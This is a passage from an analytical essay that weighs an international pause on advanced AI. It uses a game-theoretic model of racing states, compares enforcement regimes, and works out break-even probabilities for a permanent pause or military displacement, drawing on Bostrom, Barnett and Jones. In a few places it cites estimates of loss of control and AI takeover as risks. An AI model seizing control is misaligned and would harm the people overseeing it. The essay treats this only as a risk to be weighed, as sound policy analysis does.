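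If its rival races, a state can expect 0.2 − 0.12C from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C from racing, so it does better to pause only if C is more than 7.5. When C is between 1.5 and 7.5, each state prefers to do whatever the other does, so its choice depends on how confident it is that the other is pausing.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Confidence a state needs that its rival is pausing |
|---|---|
| 1 | No level is enough; it races anyway |
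| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 8 | None; it pauses anyway |

The more a state fears losing control of AI, the less reason it has to cheat and the less proof it needs that its rival is complying. Imperfect inspections might be enough if both governments had this fear, but a government that cared mainly about winning would cheat whenever it expected to get away with it.

In the full model, the states have the strongest incentive to race when they are nearly level, as the United States and China are in AI models. If one state is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the other races to catch up. A mutual pause becomes more likely if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if governments are less certain that anyone can build superintelligence.

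The model may make pausing look safer than it is, because it assumes that a state that pauses avoids all risk of causing a catastrophe and can still win. A real pause might end with the safety problems unsolved. The model also treats each state as a single rational player, but a president may fear losing control while the defence ministry fears losing the race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a moratorium could fail for lack of verification even if both states would benefit from it. Their paper had not been peer reviewed when they released it as a preprint in May 2026.

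### How stronger enforcement could prolong a pause

Stronger enforcement reduces the amount of work that moves into secret programmes, but it also prevents the visible progress by rivals that would push governments to end a pause. The inspectors and the companies that supplied their equipment would have a financial interest in keeping the pause going. The table compares three levels of enforcement.

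| Enforcement | Work it could miss | Effect on ending the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for companies only | All military work | Progress by armed forces and other countries creates pressure to resume |
| A chip register and inspections that include military sites | Small clusters and better algorithms | Rivals progress more slowly, so there is less pressure |
| The same, with limits on research and supervision of researchers | Work by very small groups | Little progress anywhere, and new powers over people that officials may want to keep |

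Penalties for leaving a treaty have a similar effect. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. These requirements would deter a government that wanted to start a military programme, but also one that had concluded the danger was over.

Enforcement can also make a pause easier to end. Governments that trust each other's chip registers could raise a compute cap together in steps, with less fear that one of them had secretly prepared to leap ahead. Peter Barnett points out that governments need largely the same monitoring whether they want to halt AI development, slow it or steer it. They could therefore lift the cap and keep the inspections, which would end the pause but leave in place some of the enforcement system that Belrose feared.

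A treaty could set separate end dates for the compute cap, the chip register and the limits on research. People worried about tyranny would probably want the research limits to end first, because these reach furthest into people's lives. But training would then get cheaper faster, and inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters to enforce whatever cap remained.

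## How likely must either outcome be before a pause is not worth it?

A pause is worth it only if it reduces the danger from AI by enough to outweigh the risk that it never ends or that the work moves to the military. A simple comparison with invented numbers shows roughly how likely those outcomes can be before a pause is no longer worth it.

Suppose a good future with advanced AI is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that the probability of the good future is 0.80 without a pause and 0.85 with a pause that works, meaning that governments eventually lift it and nobody evades it.

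### The break-even points

Suppose there is a probability q that governments never lift the pause, and that a world without advanced AI is worth V. The pause is then worth 0.85(1 − q) + Vq on average. It breaks even when this equals 0.80, the value of not pausing, which gives q = 0.05/(0.85 − V).

If a world without advanced AI is worth nothing, the pause stops being worthwhile once the chance that it never ends exceeds 0.05/0.85, or about 6 per cent. If that world is worth 0.5, the limit is 0.05/0.35, or about 14 per cent.

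Leaving aside the risk that a pause becomes permanent, suppose AI has a 0.70 chance of going well if the military takes over the work. If d is the probability of this displacement, the pause breaks even when 0.85(1 − d) + 0.70d = 0.80, so d is 0.05/0.15, or one in three. The 0.70 is debatable, and at 0.60 the limit falls to one in five. At 0.80, displacement could cancel the benefit of a pause but never make it worse than having no pause.

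Both risks reduce the same gain of 0.05. If V is 0, a 3 per cent chance that the pause never ends removes about half of that gain, so the highest chance of displacement at which a pause is still worthwhile falls from 33 to 16 per cent. Stricter enforcement can also prolong a pause, so inspections that made displacement 10 percentage points less likely would be worthwhile only if they raised the chance of a never-ending pause by less than 1.8 points (if V is 0) or 4.3 points (if V is 0.5).

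The table varies the amount of risk that a pause removes, starting from the same 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| Risk removed by a pause that works | Limit for a never-ending pause, V = 0 | Limit for a never-ending pause, V = 0.5 | Limit for displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 5 points | 6% | 14% | 33% |
| 10 points | 11% | 25% | 50% |
| 15 points | 16% | 33% | 60% |

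The amount of risk removed matters most. Raising it from 1 point to 15 makes the first limit about 13 times as high, while raising V from 0 to 0.5 makes the limit less than three times as high in every case.

### How much risk would a pause remove?

Experts disagree widely about this. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under a plan with strong international cooperation and ten years of slowed development, and at 75 per cent with almost no dedicated safety effort. If takeover were the only danger, those figures would justify the slower plan even if V were 0 and the slowdown had a 73 per cent chance of never ending. But the slower plan also includes far more safety work, so a pause alone would probably remove less risk.

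Some writers on AI risk think a well-timed five-year slowdown could halve it. Others doubt that even a long delay would reduce it by more than a little. If Nora Belrose is right that a pause would hold back the research needed to make AI safe, a pause might not reduce the risk at all. It would then not be worthwhile even if it were certain to end on time.

*Pausing AI is positive expected value* compares a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome if developers rush to superintelligence in 2034 with a 70 per cent chance if they wait until 2100. The good outcome is worth so much in this calculation that 66 more years of present-day suffering hardly affect the result. The chance that the pause becomes permanent would affect it much more. If a permanent pause were worth nothing compared with the good outcome, waiting would be better only if that chance were below about 29 per cent.

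### A long delay and a pause that never ends

The comparison so far rests on the assumption that a successful pause does no harm, however long it lasts. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the best-known argument for treating delay as almost harmless. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle the 10^13 stars of the local supercluster and support about 10^10 people around each. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay.

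Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a small share of the opportunity. If the opportunity lasted one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1 per cent of it, about as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing it all. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by a single percentage point.

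Bostrom's argument supports a very long pause but not a permanent one. He defined existential risk to include extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. If people need advanced AI to settle the stars, giving it up for ever would count as an existential catastrophe under that definition. An online reference entry, *Astronomical waste*, also distinguishes the loss from delayed expansion from the much larger loss from failed expansion. A pause that removed five percentage points of existential risk but had a 7 per cent chance of never ending would therefore not be worth it by Bostrom's reasoning.

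Matthew Barnett thinks the argument for long delays relies on four assumptions, none of them overwhelmingly compelling:

- twice as many resources produce twice as much value;
- other people could replace everyone alive today without serious moral loss;
- a long delay would not change how good the eventual civilisation was;
- well-being in the distant future counts as much as well-being now.

He considers the third especially weak. He asks why we should worry so much about giving AI the right values if human values would stay intact through a million years of cultural and biological change.

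Bostrom anticipated part of this, writing that his conclusion would survive some discounting of the future and required only that a significant part of what matters grow with the number of people. But with even slight discounting, a delay of millions of years would lose a very large share of the future's value. If each year of delay loses 1 per cent of the remaining value, a pause that raises the chance of a good future from 0.80 to 0.85 breaks even at about six years. At 0.1 per cent a year, it breaks even at about 60. Barnett's third objection is much weaker against delays this short, because values would have little time to change.

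Barnett's estimate that an indefinite pause is 10 to 50 per cent likely covers any open-ended delay of more than ten years, so it can't be compared directly with the 6 per cent limit. He did not find a permanent pause particularly plausible. Suppose a pause has a 70 per cent chance of ending quickly, a 27 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 3 per cent chance of never ending, with V at 0. If delay loses no value, the pause is worth 0.97 × 0.85, or 0.82, which is better than 0.80. If each year of delay loses 1 per cent of the value, the pause is worth only about 0.78. People who agree on the forecast can therefore disagree about whether a pause is worth it, because they disagree about how much value delay loses.

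### What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Superintelligence could prevent some of those deaths if it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who cares only about people who already exist would have to weigh speed against safety. He worked through the consequences in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

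He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for x up to about 97 per cent.

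A pause offers a third choice, which is to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the risk today, and let research reduce it at a continuous rate r. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The delay that gives living people the most expected years is

t = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies the formula to a few round inputs.

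| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and research reduces it fairly slowly. A short delay is enough if research is very fast. If research is very slow and the starting risk is modest, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay.

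In Bostrom's more realistic version of the model, the best delay is usually longer if people value later years less or dislike gambling with the years they already have. It is shorter if they expect life to be much better after superintelligence. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also shortens it, because old, sick and poor people generally gain from an earlier launch.

Whether a pause is worth it also depends on when it starts. Bostrom expects safety research to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can test that system and use it to help with the research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date depends on the results, so developers should launch early if the system keeps passing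 and wait if it keeps failing. A pause at this late stage resembles the "surgical" pause in Scott Alexander's list much more than a moratorium that starts now.

The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. With a more realistic death rate, most of the delays in the table would be longer.

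The model's values can also be used in the break-even comparison. For people alive today, 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 3 per cent as much as 1,400 years with it, so the highest acceptable chance of a permanent pause stays close to 6 per cent if delay itself does no harm. But with Bostrom's death rate, a delay of about two and a half years would be enough to cancel the benefit of lowering risk by five percentage points. At the actual death rate, the delay would have to last about eight years.

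Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a recommendation. In his preface to an online version of the paper, he wrote that he had set aside the analysis that counts future generations. He also wrote, in a reply to a reader, that he would not defend concern for existing people alone as the correct view. In the paper, he lists several ways a pause could backfire, including a moratorium that becomes a permanent ban and an exemption that moves work to the military, but he doesn't estimate how likely either is.

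Concern for living people can also justify large sacrifices for safety. The economist Charles Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that American regulators generally value preventing one death at $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the danger was justified in most of its scenarios, even if future generations counted for nothing. But unlike a pause, spending money on safety does not postpone new medicines. If spending could remove as much risk as a pause, a pause would be harder to justify.

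### What a world without advanced AI is worth

In the break-even comparison, V is the value of a world without advanced AI relative to the good future people hope for. V is low for anyone who expects superintelligence to end most disease and ageing. A world without advanced AI would also remain exposed to other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed those dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

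V is higher for people who expect less from superintelligence. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) argues that there is too little reason to think developers are close to a system that could solve major human problems, and so too little to justify taking substantial risks to build one. Most proposed pauses would also leave existing models in use, and these may provide some of the benefits people want. If V exceeds 0.80, even a pause that was certain to become permanent would be better than going ahead.

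A low chance of success without a pause has the same effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, propose a treaty with no time limit. Bostrom says even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses might help make the transition safe. Stuart Russell signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence but considered it a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

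Other people want a ban that never ends. Some think creating conscious machines would be wrong, and better safety research would not answer that objection. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* argues that the problem of controlling a superintelligence has no solution. Suppose, for that reason, that the chance of a good future is 0.05 with or without a temporary pause, and that V is 0.5. A pause that ends gains nothing, while one that never ends gains 0.45. On those assumptions, a pause is more worthwhile the more likely it is to become permanent.
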